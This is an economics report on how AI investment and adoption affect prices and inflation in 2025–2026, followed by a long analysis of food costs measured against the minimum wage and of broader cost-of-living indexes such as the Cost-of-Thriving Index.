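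Labour and materials contributed less to price growth in AI-intensive industries than elsewhere. Measured by year-to-year changes, labour's share of costs also fell more in those industries, for workers with and without degrees, which would fit firms using AI in place of some staff. This result is fragile because it does not appear in the levels of the cost shares. On average, labour's share fell by nearly the same amount in both groups, from 35.8% to 34.5% in AI-intensive industries and from 31.0% to 29.9% in the others.

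The energy shock of 2022 is the main reason to doubt that AI caused the 2-point difference. Oil and gas prices jumped after Russia invaded Ukraine. The year effect removes only the part of the jump that hit every industry equally, but airlines and chemical plants use far more fuel than law firms or software companies. Prices would have risen faster in industries that use more fuel even if nobody had used AI. Fuel prices fell back in 2023, which reverses some of this effect, but other costs took longer to affect prices.

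The timing is also a problem. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so one of the two years was almost over before most firms had tried generative AI. Firms were using older kinds of AI, such as fraud detection, but they had been doing so since before 2022. Highfill and Samuels got similar price results when they ranked industries by AI use in 2018. That could mean early adopters had begun to benefit, or that industries that adopt AI early were less exposed to inflation.

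The 2 points are also weak evidence about the cost of living. Highfill and Samuels weighted every industry equally, regardless of size, because they wanted to learn how AI affects an industry rather than the whole economy. Their prices include sales between businesses. They make no causal claim, and they mention that firms facing high AI costs may have temporarily underpaid their workers.

If the AI-intensive industries produced a quarter of output, a 2-point effect would lower price growth across the economy by about half a point a year. An effect that large should have shown up in productivity by now. Yet Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman*, reports that by March 2026 Goldman Sachs had found no meaningful relationship between AI and economy-wide productivity, although companies that measured particular tasks reported gains of around 30%. Most of the 2 points probably reflects which industries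 the inflation of 2022 hit hardest.

Bontadini and colleagues, in a draft from the same month as the BEA paper, also find less change than the price of AI alone would suggest. That price is falling fast enough to make wide use likely in the coming years. But their estimates of how firms replace one input with another suggest that most firms have not yet reorganised their work around AI, and that AI often speeds up tasks that were not limiting production. The gains they observe are concentrated among software producers, which make up about 6% of the non-farm economy but contributed more than 40% of its recent acceleration in TFP growth.

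### When savings reach the buyer

Where AI does cut a firm's costs, the price depends on pass-through, the share of the saving that reaches the buyer. Highfill and Samuels expect firms in competitive markets to pass savings on. How much competition this takes, and how many rivals must have the same technology, is easiest to see in the Cournot model, a textbook account of a market with a few sellers. When each firm decides how much to sell and demand falls steadily as the price rises,

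price = (A + the sum of all firms' unit costs) ÷ (n + 1)

where *n* is the number of firms and *A* is the price at which nobody would buy. Suppose four firms can each prepare a contract for $100, and *A* is $200. The price is (200 + 400) ÷ 5, or $120. If AI saves one of the firms $20 a contract, the price falls by only $4, to $116, and that firm keeps most of its saving as profit. If all four save $20, the price falls by $16, to $104.

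| Number of firms | Price fall if one firm saves $20 | Price fall if every firm saves $20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| 2 | $6.67 | $13.33 |
| 4 | $4.00 | $16.00 |
| 9 | $2.00 | $18.00 |

Buyers gain little from the first firm to adopt AI, however good its results, and gain most once its rivals have caught up. Any firm can rent the same leading models, which should help rivals catch up and so favour buyers. Buyers would gain less where the saving depends on something rivals cannot rent, such as years of private customer records. Firms also pass on less of their savings where an insurer pays the bill, as with clinics, or where a permit limits supply, as with housebuilding.

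The company that sells the AI can take the saving through the price it charges. If only one supplier had software that saved a law practice $20 a contract, it could charge almost $20, and the practice's clients would get nothing. Developers that sell access to their models face strong competition, which is one reason Roodman and Bye see such steep price falls. Makers of office software have had more freedom to raise prices because their customers' files and habits are tied to one program. Lichtenberg reports that Microsoft raised the price of a personal Microsoft 365 subscription by 30% in January 2025, Adobe raised a photography plan by 50% soon afterwards, and Intuit raised its QuickBooks accounting software by 45% that August, each alongside new AI features.

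Chip makers have so far collected more of the money spent on AI than anyone else. Bontadini and colleagues estimate that they sold about $180 billion of AI chips in 2025, two and a half times the $72 billion customers spent on AI software and services. The buyers of those chips are betting on future sales. If those sales come and AI companies still compete strongly, users will get much of the benefit. If a few companies end up with most of the computing capacity, they can charge more.

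### What data centres have made more expensive

A typical AI data centre that draws a gigawatt of power, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces, costs $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Servers account for 60% of the total cost of owning one. Factories for memory chips take years to build, so when data-centre developers suddenly want far more memory, they bid against the makers of laptops, phones and cars for the existing supply.

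Manuel Abecasis, an economist at Goldman Sachs, estimated in May 2026 that AI had added about 0.3 percentage points to core PCE inflation over the previous year, and about 0.1 points to core CPI inflation. He expected it to add the same amount over the next twelve months. Core inflation excludes food and energy. The CPI, or consumer price index, is the measure usually reported in the news. The PCE index covers a wider range of household spending, and the Federal Reserve uses it for its 2% target. AI probably adds more to PCE inflation because software has a larger weight in that index.

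Lichtenberg's report gives three ways in which the AI boom raises prices:

- Electronics cost more because of the demand for memory chips and batteries.
- Software subscriptions cost more, as with Microsoft, Adobe and Intuit.
- Electricity costs more because data centres use so much of it. American output of electricity had been flat for over a decade, then grew by about 2.5% a year in 2024 and 2025 and by 3% in the year to March 2026. Goldman expects electricity to add 0.1 to 0.2 points to overall PCE inflation over the next couple of years.

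Part of the increase in software prices may come from how statisticians measure it. Goldman points out that the official figures make no allowance for new AI features, so the whole increase counts as inflation. Zhu makes a related point about the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which prices software in the CPI by comparing each product with itself over time. The true rise is smaller if customers value the features, but subscribers who never wanted them still pay 30% more.

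Electronics prices may rise further. David Kelly, chief global strategist at J.P. Morgan Asset Management, said that manufacturers had passed on only some of their higher memory costs. Because more expensive memory affects every laptop maker at once, buyers will probably pay for most of the increase eventually.

These amounts are modest. Adding 0.3 points to inflation in each of two years leaves prices 0.6% higher than they would otherwise be. The added inflation also ends when memory and power supplies catch up with demand, because a price that has risen and stays there no longer adds to inflation.

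### Fuel and the October figures

Most of the rise in American inflation during 2026 came from fuel. In the year to February, before the war with Iran disrupted oil supplies, consumer prices rose by 2.4% and petrol prices fell by 5.6% (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). Energy prices then jumped 10.9% in March alone. By May, inflation had reached 4.2%, and energy accounted for more than 60% of that month's rise in prices (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Consumer Price Index*, May 2026).

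The October inflation report came out on 10 November, a week after midterm elections in which the cost of living was a major issue. Prices rose 0.4% in October, while analysts had expected 0.3% (Cameron 2026, *Inflation report finds prices rose faster than expected before midterms*). The table gives seasonally adjusted monthly changes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

| Month in 2026 | All items | Energy | Electricity | All items except food and energy |
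|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 0.6% | 3.8% | 2.1% | 0.4% |
| May | 0.5% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| June | −0.4% | −5.7% | −1.0% | 0.0% |
| July | 0.1% | −1.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| August | 0.4% | 2.1% | −0.2% | 0.3% |
| September | 0.6% | 5.2% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| October | 0.4% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 0.3% |

The report gives no annual inflation rate because the BLS collected no survey data in October 2025, during a government shutdown. Most October 2026 prices therefore have no year-earlier figure to compare with. The index was 336.9 in September 2026, 3.7% above September 2025, and 337.5 in October. It rose about 3.9% over the 13 months from September 2025, or roughly 3.6% a year.

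Petrol is one of the few items with an annual figure, and it cost 37.4% more than in October 2025. It made up about 3% of the index before the increase, so it added about 1.1 points to inflation over the year:

0.374 × 0.03 = 0.011

AI explains perhaps 0.2 points of an inflation rate of about 3.6%, while petrol explains more than five times as much. Goldman estimates that AI added 0.1 points to CPI inflation, excluding energy. Electricity prices rose 4.6% over the year, according to Lichtenberg, but electricity is 2.5% of the index, so data centres would have added only about another 0.1 points even if they had caused the whole increase.

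The monthly figures are consistent with this. Overall inflation rose and fell with energy prices, and prices dropped in June when fuel became cheaper, even though companies kept building data centres. AI is more likely to be part of the slower underlying inflation. Prices excluding food and energy rose by about 1.7% in the seven months to October, or roughly 3% a year. That is well above 2%, but rents, wages and the effect of fuel costs on things like air fares also contribute.

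### Warsh and the Federal Reserve

How soon AI will start lowering prices matters to the Federal Reserve because interest rates take months to affect the economy. Kevin Warsh, who became chairman in May 2026, had argued that AI would make the economy more efficient, so that it could grow faster without more inflation and the Fed could perhaps cut rates. But the Fed raised rates by a quarter of a point in September, its first increase since 2023, and left them unchanged in October.

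Speaking in Bangkok on 16 October, Warsh called AI spending a "shock" that central bankers had to recognise, because it was raising demand before it raised supply. He expected AI to make the economy more productive eventually, but thought the path there would be "very bumpy", ABC News reported. He also said nobody yet knew what the market for the technology would look like or who would make the money.

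A month later, at a conference in San Francisco on 16 November, Warsh shifted his emphasis again. He said that AI could speed up the discovery of new ideas and keep growth well above its long-run average, but warned of widespread job losses and of a steep fall in share prices if the investment in AI does not pay off. He did not mention inflation, although many of his colleagues blame data-centre building for faster price rises, according to the Associated Press' *U.S. Fed chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact* (2026). Many of his colleagues had signalled support for further rate increases, possibly as soon as December.

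Warsh has changed his account of the next few years more than his view of where AI leads. Goldman has a similar forecast, which Lichtenberg calls "up then down." It expects AI to add to inflation while companies build, then lower it once productivity gains become widespread, until higher wages offset the effect. A St. Louis Fed working paper warned in March that if the Fed cut rates because of optimism about AI and the productivity gains came late, inflation could stay above target even after they arrived.

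Kelly also expects AI to reduce inflation eventually, partly because it will make prices easier for shoppers to compare. This would increase pass-through, since firms could keep less of their cost savings. His other reason is that AI will weaken workers' bargaining power. Slower pay growth would lower inflation, but it wouldn't make things more affordable if pay growth slowed as much as inflation.

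## Food cost relative to the minimum wage

The food-to-minimum-wage ratio is the retail cost of a fixed list of foods divided by the legal hourly minimum wage. It gives the number of hours someone earning that wage must work to buy everything on the list. If a week's food costs $100 and the minimum wage is $10 an hour, the ratio is 10 hours. An inflation rate cannot show whether food has become easier to afford because it leaves out pay, which the ratio includes.

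Everybody buys food, and a pound of potatoes is much the same now as it was in 1986, unlike a telephone. The minimum wage is the lowest legal wage, and governments publish it, so anyone can work out the ratio of food prices to the minimum wage without a pay survey. Ashenfelter (2012) traced the idea of measuring pay by what it buys back at least to the price edicts of the Roman emperor Diocletian in AD 301.

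### One dinner and two wages

The American Farm Bureau Federation, a farmers' lobby, has priced a Thanksgiving dinner for ten people every year since 1986. Volunteers record what their local shops charge for 12 items, including a 16-pound turkey, stuffing, sweet potatoes, rolls and ingredients for a pumpkin pie. The survey is informal, according to Florida Farm Bureau's *Average Cost Thanksgiving Dinner Continues Decline* (2025).

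Human Progress reports that the dinner cost $28.74 in 1986 and $55.18 in 2025, a rise of 92%. Over the same years the average blue-collar wage rose from $8.92 an hour to $31.33, or 251%. Dividing price by wage gives

1986: 28.74 ÷ 8.92 = 3.22 hours

2025: 55.18 ÷ 31.33 = 1.76 hours

which is a fall of 45%. The Department of Labor lists a federal minimum wage of $3.35 in 1986 and $7.25 in 2025. At those wages the same dinner took

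1986: 28.74 ÷ 3.35 = 8.58 hours

2025: 55.18 ÷ 7.25 = 7.61 hours

which is a fall of only 11%. Both calculations use the same food at the same prices, so nothing that happened on farms or in shops can explain the gap between 45% and 11%. Blue-collar pay rose 3.5-fold, while Congress raised the minimum 2.2-fold. If the minimum had risen as fast as blue-collar pay, it would have reached $11.77 in 2025, and the dinner would have taken 4.7 hours, also 45% fewer than in 1986.

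Comparing both with prices in general separates the effect of cheaper food from the effect of the law. Consumer prices rose about 2.9-fold over these years and the dinner's price 1.9-fold, so the dinner became about 35% cheaper relative to other things. The federal minimum lost about 27% of its purchasing power. Together these give

hours in 2025 ÷ hours in 1986 = 0.65 ÷ 0.73 = 0.89

So a minimum wage that had merely kept up with prices would have cut the dinner to 5.6 hours.

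The price of the Thanksgiving dinner has also changed a good deal since 2014, although the federal minimum wage has not. The 2014 price comes from Michigan Public's *The price of a traditional Thanksgiving feast (and a few untraditional alternatives)* (2014), the 2020 and 2021 prices from Leonhardt's *Thanksgiving dinners will cost an eye-popping 14% more this year* (2021), and the later prices from Greenwood's *How much will Thanksgiving dinner cost Americans in 2026* (2026).

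| Year | Dinner for ten | Hours at the federal minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | $28.74 | 8.6 |
| 2014 | $49.41 | 6.8 |
| 2020 | $46.90 | 6.5 |
| 2021 | $53.31 | 7.4 |
| 2022 | $64.05 | 8.8 |
| 2024 | $58.08 | 8.0 |
| 2025 | $55.18 | 7.6 |
| 2026 | $58.63 | 8.1 |

In 2022 the dinner took more work at the federal minimum wage than it had in 1986, because food prices had jumped after the pandemic and the minimum wage had not changed in 13 years. American farms had not become less productive since the 1980s.

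### All groceries since 1984

The federal minimum wage began at 25 cents in 1938 and changes only when Congress passes a law. It stayed at $3.35 from 1981 to 1990 and at $5.15 from 1997 to 2007, and it has been $7.25 since July 2009. The current rate comes from a 2007 law, the first increase in a decade, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Fair Labor Standards Act*. States can set higher minimums, and 30 states and the District of Columbia did so in 2024, according to UC Davis' *What are the characteristics of minimum wage workers?*

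A Thanksgiving dinner is a small and unusual basket. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a price index for all food that people buy to eat at home, available in the St. Louis Fed's FRED database under *Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers*. The index averages 100 for 1982–84, so its value can be read as the price in dollars of groceries that cost $100 then. The table divides that price by the federal minimum wage and by California's minimum wage, which was $3.35 in the mid-1980s and is now $16.90.

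| Date | Price of the groceries | Federal minimum | Hours at federal minimum | California minimum | Hours at California minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1984 | $103 | $3.35 | 30.6 | $3.35 | 30.6 |
| Late 1986 | $109 | $3.35 | 32.4 | $3.35 | 32.4 |
| Late 1989 | $125 | $3.35 | 37.4 | $4.25 | 29.5 |
| Late 1991 | $135 | $4.25 | 31.8 | $4.25 | 31.8 |
| Early 2007 | $199 | $5.15 | 38.6 | $7.50 | 26.5 |
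| Early 2010 | $216 | $7.25 | 29.7 | $8.00 | 26.9 |
| Late 2019 | $242 | $7.25 | 33.3 | $12.00 | 20.1 |
| Late 2022 | $297 | $7.25 | 40.9 | $15.00 | 19.8 |
| September 2025 | $315 | $7.25 | 43.5 | $16.50 | 19.1 |
| September 2026 | $321 | $7.25 | 44.3 | $16.90 | 19.0 |

The last price is an estimate, made by raising FRED's September 2025 figure by the 1.8% annual increase that Greenwood reports. California's minimum wages for 2019 and 2022 are the rates for larger employers.

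At the federal minimum wage, the hours of work needed to buy these groceries rise gradually while Congress leaves the wage unchanged and drop when Congress raises it. They fell by 23% between early 2007 and early 2010, even though groceries became 8% more expensive, and have since risen by 49% to the highest level in the table. At California's minimum wage, the same groceries take 41% less work than in 1986.

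The California column uses national prices, which is probably fair. Greenwood gives the Thanksgiving dinner's price as $58.74 in the West, almost exactly the national average, and $54.33 in the South, where several states still use the federal minimum wage of $7.25. A worker earning that minimum in the South needs 7.5 hours to buy the dinner, while one earning $16.90 in California needs 3.5.

Whether food has become more affordable can depend on the basket chosen. From 1986 to 2026, the price of the dinner doubled, while the price of groceries in general nearly tripled. At the federal minimum wage, the dinner takes 6% fewer hours of work to buy than in 1986, while the trolley of groceries takes 37% more. Turkey makes up 40% of the dinner's cost, and like chicken it has become cheap to raise. Shops also discount it heavily in November. The volunteers paid about $1.48 a pound in 2026, while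 Greenwood cites advertised prices averaging 96 cents a pound for frozen birds under 16 pounds. At that price, the dinner would take over an hour less work, though some of the lowest offers required customers to spend another $20 to $50.

The change is smaller at average pay than at either minimum wage. At the blue-collar wage, the groceries took 12.2 hours of work in 1986 and 10.1 in 2025, a fall of 17%, or about half a per cent a year. Economist Writing Every Day's *Groceries in November 2025 are the Most Affordable They Have Ever Been* finds that groceries have become more than twice as affordable relative to average wages since 1947, but with little progress between the early 1970s and the 1990s. Because the decline since 1986 has been slow, it would be easy to see at average pay if AI made groceries cheap quickly.

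### A week's food for a family

Official food plans reflect a household's needs more closely than an index does. The US Department of Agriculture designs the Thrifty Food Plan as a nutritious diet at low cost, and USDA (2026) put its cost at $236.10 a week in June 2026 for a couple with two children of primary-school age. Earning that much before tax takes 32.6 hours at the federal minimum wage. If one parent worked 40 hours a week at that wage, the plan would take 81% of the family's $290 in pre-tax earnings. At California's minimum wage, the plan takes 14 hours of work, or 35% of full-time pay.

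Few families on such low pay face the full cost, because the government helps to pay for the food. The plan sets the maximum benefit under SNAP, the federal food-assistance programme. As No Kid Hungry (2025), a campaign against child hunger, explains, the formula assumes that a household can spend 30% of its net income on food and covers the rest:

benefit = cost of the plan − 0.30 × net income

The plan's cost for the 2026 fiscal year was about $994 a month for a family of four. A family of that size with a net income of $1,000 a month is expected to spend $300 of it on food and receives $694 in benefits. Its own share equals about 41 hours of work a month at the federal minimum wage, compared with 137 hours for the full cost. A family with no earnings receives the whole $994. The full cost still equals 137 hours of minimum-wage work, but nobody in that family is working those hours, so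 whether they can eat depends on the benefit.

The food plan's cost is also hard to compare over long periods because USDA has changed the basket, with new versions starting in September 1999, April 2007 and June 2021. The 2021 revision raised the plan's cost by about a fifth because USDA changed what it counted as an adequate low-cost diet. With the minimum wage fixed at $7.25, the hours of work needed to buy the plan would have risen by about a fifth even if food prices had not changed. Since then, USDA has updated the cost monthly using price indexes for items such as eggs and vegetables.

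The plan assumes that families prepare every meal and snack at home, but the ratio leaves out the time this takes. A machine that cooked dinner could save a family several hours a week without changing the ratio.

### Big Macs per hour

Ashenfelter's measure divides the hourly wage of a McDonald's crew member by the price of a Big Mac, which gives the number of Big Macs that an hour of work buys. It uses one product instead of a basket, and actual pay instead of a legal minimum. McDonald's crews everywhere use much the same procedures and equipment, so differences in the figure have little to do with how people do the job.

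In 2007 McDonald's crew members earned $7.33 an hour in the United States and 46 cents in India, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Big Mac, Big Real Wage Differences* (2012). NBER's *Comparing Real Wages* reports that an hour's pay bought between 3.09 Big Macs, in Japan, and 0.35, in India and Latin America. A Japanese worker therefore needed about 19 minutes to earn one, and an Indian worker nearly three hours.

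Indian restaurant crews used the same grills and instructions as Japanese crews, but their pay bought about a ninth as much food. The production method cannot explain this gap. Restaurants have to pay roughly what other nearby employers pay, and workers in the rest of the Indian economy produced and earned much less than workers in Japan. Between 2000 and 2007, the number of Big Macs an hour's pay could buy grew by over 50% in India and China, because pay was rising across both economies. It fell slightly in the United States.

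In poorer countries the pay that a large employer offers is often a better guide than the legal minimum, since many people work in informal jobs where nobody enforces the minimum. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Bank use income instead of wages. They estimate the cost of the cheapest combination of local foods that would meet dietary guidelines in each country, and compare it with what people have left after other basic needs. In 2024 this healthy diet cost an average of about $4.46 a person a day, adjusted for differences in price levels between countries, and about 2.6 billion people could not afford it. Because the comparison uses income, it includes subsistence farmers, pensioners and people without jobs.

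The legal minimum wage can fall far behind pay in ordinary low-wage jobs, as it has in the United States. *The U.S. Low-Wage Structure* (Ashenfelter and Jurajda, 2024) uses pay and prices collected by telephone from most of the country's McDonald's restaurants every summer from 2016 to 2023. Over that period, average starting pay for trained crew rose from $8.53 to $13.15 an hour, and the number of Big Macs an hour's pay could buy rose from 1.92 to 2.34. A Big Mac became more affordable at McDonald's wages, taking 26 minutes of work instead of 31. It became less affordable at the federal minimum, taking about 46 minutes instead of 37, because its price rose by about a quarter while the minimum stayed at $7.25.

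In 2016, 16% of the restaurants paid exactly $7.25. By 2023 only 0.2% did. In Mississippi, which had the lowest pay of any state, the share fell from 68% to 1%. Crew pay rose fastest in 2021, by 17%, when employers were short of staff after the pandemic. It rose most that year where the minimum wage had not gone up.

Ashenfelter and Jurajda also estimated what the restaurants would have paid without a minimum wage. An hour of work would have bought 7% fewer Big Macs in 2016, but only 2% fewer in 2023. Until 2020, states tended to raise their minimum wages in step with what employers would have paid anyway. So when food cost falls relative to a state's rising minimum wage, a strong job market may be part of the reason, along with legislation.

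### When the wage is part of the price

A higher minimum wage makes food more expensive, since shops, kitchens and packing plants employ many low-paid people. Ashenfelter and Jurajda's *Wages, Minimum Wages, and Price Pass-Through* finds that the price of a Big Mac rises by about 0.14% for each 1% rise in the minimum wage. If the minimum wage goes up by 10%, the burger costs 1.4% more, and the time a minimum-wage worker must work to buy it falls by 7.8%, compared with 9.1% if the price had stayed the same. The effect on groceries should be smaller because they involve no restaurant labour.

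Ashenfelter and Jurajda write the cost of a Big Mac as

price = w^a × p^(1−a)

where *w* is the local wage, *p* is the price of goods that sell for the same amount everywhere, and *a* is how strongly the price depends on local pay. Dividing the wage by the price gives

Big Macs per hour = (w ÷ p)^(1−a)

The estimate that prices rise by 0.2% for each 1% rise in pay implies that *a* is about 0.2. If pay doubled and the price of traded goods stayed the same, an hour of work would buy twice as many traded goods but only 1.74 times as many Big Macs. The difference is due to Baumol's cost disease, since the price of a Big Mac includes the wages of the crew, which have also doubled. If the product contained more local labour, say *a* = 0.6, an hour would buy only 1.32 times as much. When wages rise, food will therefore look more affordable if it is measured by a basket of raw ingredients than by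 a basket of restaurant meals.

### Who earns the minimum

Very few Americans now earn the federal minimum wage. According to FRED's *Employed*, a table of official survey data, the share of hourly workers paid the federal minimum or less fell from 13.4% in 1979 to 8.8% in 1986 and 1.0% in 2025. The 11% fall in the Thanksgiving dinner's time price is therefore based on a wage that applied to a much smaller share of hourly workers in 2025 than in 1986.

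The 1% of hourly workers paid the federal minimum or less overstates how many people earn $7.25. Of about 81.5 million hourly workers in 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts 79,000 at exactly the minimum and 765,000 below it. Most of these workers have restaurant or similar jobs, and many also receive tips, as the Bureau notes for 2024. Employers can legally pay tipped staff a lower cash wage, so a waiter recorded at $3 an hour may take home far more.

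The 10th-percentile wage, the hourly wage that a tenth of workers earn less than, is a better measure of the bottom of the pay scale because it follows the job market instead of legislation. Coalition on Human Needs' *Low-wage workers faced worsening affordability in 2025 as wage growth stalled* reports that low-wage workers' pay fell after inflation in 2025, following five years of unusually fast growth, while middle and high earners made modest gains. Food cost relative to the federal minimum wage rose throughout those five years, even though the lowest-paid workers were catching up.

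### Fuel, bird flu and Engel's law

Food prices also jump for reasons unrelated to wages or automation. A dozen eggs cost $1.40 in November 2019, briefly more than $6 in early 2025, and $2.86 by November 2025, according to Economist Writing Every Day. At $7.25 an hour, those prices equal about 12, 50 and 24 minutes of work. The spike followed outbreaks of bird flu, which forced farmers to kill many of their hens.

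Similar forces raised the price of the 2026 Thanksgiving dinner by 6%. ABC News' *Americans will pay more for Thanksgiving dinners this year, Farm Bureau says* (2026) reports that the Farm Bureau blames expensive diesel for higher costs of processing and transporting milk, rolls, potatoes and peas. Turkey prices rose by 10%, because flocks were still recovering from bird flu while Americans were buying more protein. Monthly figures are even noisier. ABC News' *Which grocery prices are rising the fastest and which are falling?* (2026) reports that grocery prices dipped in September 2026. Main Street Independent's *US grocery prices rise 0.4% as fuel costs feed food inflation* (2026) reports that they then rose by 0.4% in October, the fastest rise in six months.

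The ratio also covers a smaller share of a household's spending as its income rises, because the share spent on food falls (Engel's law). In the United States, spending on food fell from about 17% of disposable income in 1960 to 10.4% in 2024. If all food became free, the average household would gain about a tenth of its income. The poorest fifth would gain about a third of their after-tax income, but would still have to pay rent. Measures that include rent, care and transport better show whether households can afford those other costs.

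### What the ratio could show about AI

AI's effect on the ratio depends heavily on how the government sets the minimum wage. Suppose AI makes the economy grow quickly, so that average pay rises by 7% a year, while food prices rise by 1% a year and the central bank holds inflation at 2%. After ten years, food costs 10% more in dollars, overall prices are 22% higher and average pay has nearly doubled. The ratio then changes as follows.

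| How the minimum wage moves | Example | Change in the ratio after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| It stays the same | Federal minimum since 2009 | Rises 10% |
| It follows consumer prices | California in recent years | Falls 9% |
| It follows typical pay | Britain, which aims for two thirds of median pay | Falls 44% |

The economy is the same in all three rows and close to what the abundance view predicts, but someone who looked only at the federal ratio would conclude that food had become harder to afford. If the minimum wage is frozen, the ratio is the money price of food divided by a constant, so it falls only if food gets cheaper in dollars. If the minimum wage follows consumer prices, the ratio shows whether food is getting cheaper relative to other things, but it would hardly move if everything got cheaper together. The ratio approximates the time price that most workers face only if the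 minimum wage follows typical pay.

Raising the minimum wage can also reduce the hours of work needed to buy a dinner by more than automation is likely to. If Congress raised the federal minimum to $15, the 2026 dinner would take about 3.9 hours of minimum-wage work instead of 8.1, or a little more if shops passed on their higher wage bills. With the wage still at $7.25, the price of the dinner would have to fall by more than half to have the same effect.

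Smaller savings would be hard to detect. Based on the food dollar, halving farm costs would cut the grocery bill by about 9%, but the cost of the Thanksgiving dinner rose 14% in 2021 and another 20% in 2022, then fell 14% over three years. A fall would be good evidence of cheaper production only if it lasted well beyond such swings and also appeared when measured against average and 10th-percentile pay.

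The falling-wages view is even harder to test with this ratio, because employers cannot legally pay less than the minimum wage. If a machine can do a shelf-stacker's job for $5 an hour, the shop will replace the stacker with the machine rather than cut the stacker's pay to $5. The ratio then stays the same, or improves as the shop lowers its prices, even though the stacker no longer earns the wage it is based on.

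The share of employers who pay exactly the minimum wage might give an earlier warning. In 2016, 45% of McDonald's restaurants paid exactly the federal, state or local minimum that applied to them, but by 2021 only 16% did. If machines began to cap low pay, employers who now offer more than the law requires would have less reason to, and the share should rise again. A weak job market would have the same effect, so a rise would point to machines only if it persisted while unemployment among other workers was low.

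The price of a restaurant meal may be a better test of the abundance view than the price of groceries, because most of the remaining labour in food is in kitchens. By 2023, 93% of McDonald's restaurants had touch screens for ordering, and *Minimum Wages, Wages, and Price Pass-Through* (Ashenfelter and Jurajda, 2022) found that restaurants had not adopted them any faster where the minimum wage rose. Between 2016 and 2023, the price of a Big Mac rose by about 26% and grocery prices by 28%, so the burger did not become noticeably cheaper relative to groceries. But crew pay rose by 54%, which would normally have pushed the burger's price up faster. The screens may have saved enough labour to offset part of that, or owners may have accepted lower margins. If robots start to do the cooking as well, the Big Mac should become cheaper relative to groceries in the same town, whatever happens to the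 minimum wage.

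## Benchmarks for the rest of a household's budget

Several broader measures include costs that a food basket leaves out, such as rent, medical care and college. Some show American families gaining since the 1980s and others show them falling behind, mostly because they account differently for quality improvements, taxes and employer-paid health insurance.

### All consumer prices in hours of work

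Tupy and Pooley's time price, the money price divided by an hourly wage, applies to a whole basket as well as to a single item. Human Progress' *American Abundance Index* divides the consumer price index, which includes rent, medical care and tuition, by an index of average hourly pay in the private sector. Its "abundance" figure is the inverse, the amount of the basket that an hour of work buys.

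By the end of 2025 an hour of average pay bought 13.8% more of the basket than in March 2006, when the pay data start, according to Human Progress. Goods and services that had taken an hour of work to buy now took about 53 minutes. In 2025 prices rose 2.7% and pay rose 3.8%, which cut the time price by about 1%. The average gain since 2006 is roughly 0.65% a year, and at that rate the time price would take more than a century to halve, compared with the two years Altman once imagined. A real turn towards abundance would therefore be hard to miss in this index.

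Human Progress argues that time prices avoid disputes about how to adjust for inflation. That is true of a single good, but for the whole basket the calculation amounts to adjusting the average wage for inflation, so any fault in the consumer price index affects the result.

Average pay can also mislead when people lose their jobs. Suppose three workers earn $10, $20 and $30 an hour, an average of $20. If a machine replaces the $10 worker, the average rises to $25 and the time price of everything falls by 20%, although nobody's pay has gone up. Human Progress also publishes an "upskilling" version, which follows an imaginary worker from an entry-level food-service wage towards the private-sector average. It would show growing abundance even if no wage or price ever changed, because the worker moves to a better-paid job.

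Tupy and Pooley's other broad measure is about raw materials. Human Progress' *Simon Abundance Index* (2026) covers 50 commodities, including oranges and coconut oil, in 42 countries. Their time prices fell by an average of 70.9% between 1980 and 2025, so what took an hour of work now takes about 18 minutes, and an hour buys 3.44 times as much. The published index then multiplies that gain by the growth in world population:

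1.85 × 3.44 × 100 = 636

Even if commodities still took the same amount of work to buy as in 1980, the index would have risen from 100 to 185, so the 70.9% figure is the better measure of affordability. But it excludes rent, nursing and teaching, so it could improve for decades without helping a family with any of those bills.

### Five bills and one salary

Oren Cass, who runs the conservative think tank American Compass, built his Cost-of-Thriving Index around the bills that worry families most. It measures how many weeks a man with median full-time earnings must work to pay for a year of five things for a family of four. The dollar figures in the table come from American Compass (2023), and the weeks are those figures divided by weekly pay of $443 in 1985 and $1,219 in 2022.

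| Item | What the index prices | 1985 | 2022 | Weeks, 1985 | Weeks, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | Average of two official food plans | $4,550 | $13,667 | 10.3 | 11.2 |
| Housing | Three-bedroom rent in Raleigh, North Carolina | $5,560 | $18,204 | 12.6 | 14.9 |
| Health care | Full premium for an employer's family plan | $2,152 | $22,463 | 4.9 | 18.4 |
| Transport | One car driven 15,000 miles | $3,484 | $10,729 | 7.9 | 8.8 |
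| College | Half a year's cost at a public university | $1,841 | $10,669 | 4.2 | 8.8 |
| Total | | $17,586 | $75,732 | 39.7 | 62.1 |

The college figure is what a family would need to save each year for 16 years to send two children to university. By 2022 the five bills together cost more than a year's pay. For men with only a high-school education, the total rose from 43 weeks of pay to 80.

Health insurance accounts for 13.6 of the index's 22.4 extra weeks, far more than college (4.6) or housing (2.4). Halving the premium would take 9 weeks off the 2022 total, almost as much as making all food free.

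Cass deliberately does not adjust for quality. In a talk published by American Compass, he points out that the official price index for new cars hardly changed between 1996 and 2018, while the sticker price of an entry-level Dodge Caravan rose by about $8,000. Statisticians count the extra $8,000 as payment for a better van. Cass agrees, and accepts that material living standards have risen, but he argues that a family that needs a new minivan still has to find the money. Likewise, everybody pays the higher premiums that fund new leukaemia treatments, which few families will ever use.

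### Taxes, quality and who pays the premium

Scott Winship of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) and the economist Jeremy Horpedahl recalculated the index in AEI's *The Cost of Thriving Has Fallen* (2023). Each change they made shrinks the increase:

- With corrected costs for insurance, college and housing, the total rose by just over 10 weeks instead of 22.
- After an allowance for better quality, it rose by less than 4 weeks.
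- After federal taxes, it was lower in 2022 than in 1985, mainly because the child tax credit turned a family that used to pay tax into one that receives money.
- For all full-time workers, including women and younger people, it fell by 7.5 weeks after taxes.

The insurance problem is the easiest to check. Employers pay most of the premium for a typical family plan, on top of the cash wage that Cass uses. Rising premiums have probably held that wage down already, so charging the family for the whole premium counts the same cost twice. *On the Cost of Thriving Index* makes the same objection. If workers paid 27% of the premium in both years, roughly their share in 2022, the total would rise from 36.2 weeks to 48.7, an increase of 12.5 weeks instead of 22.4.

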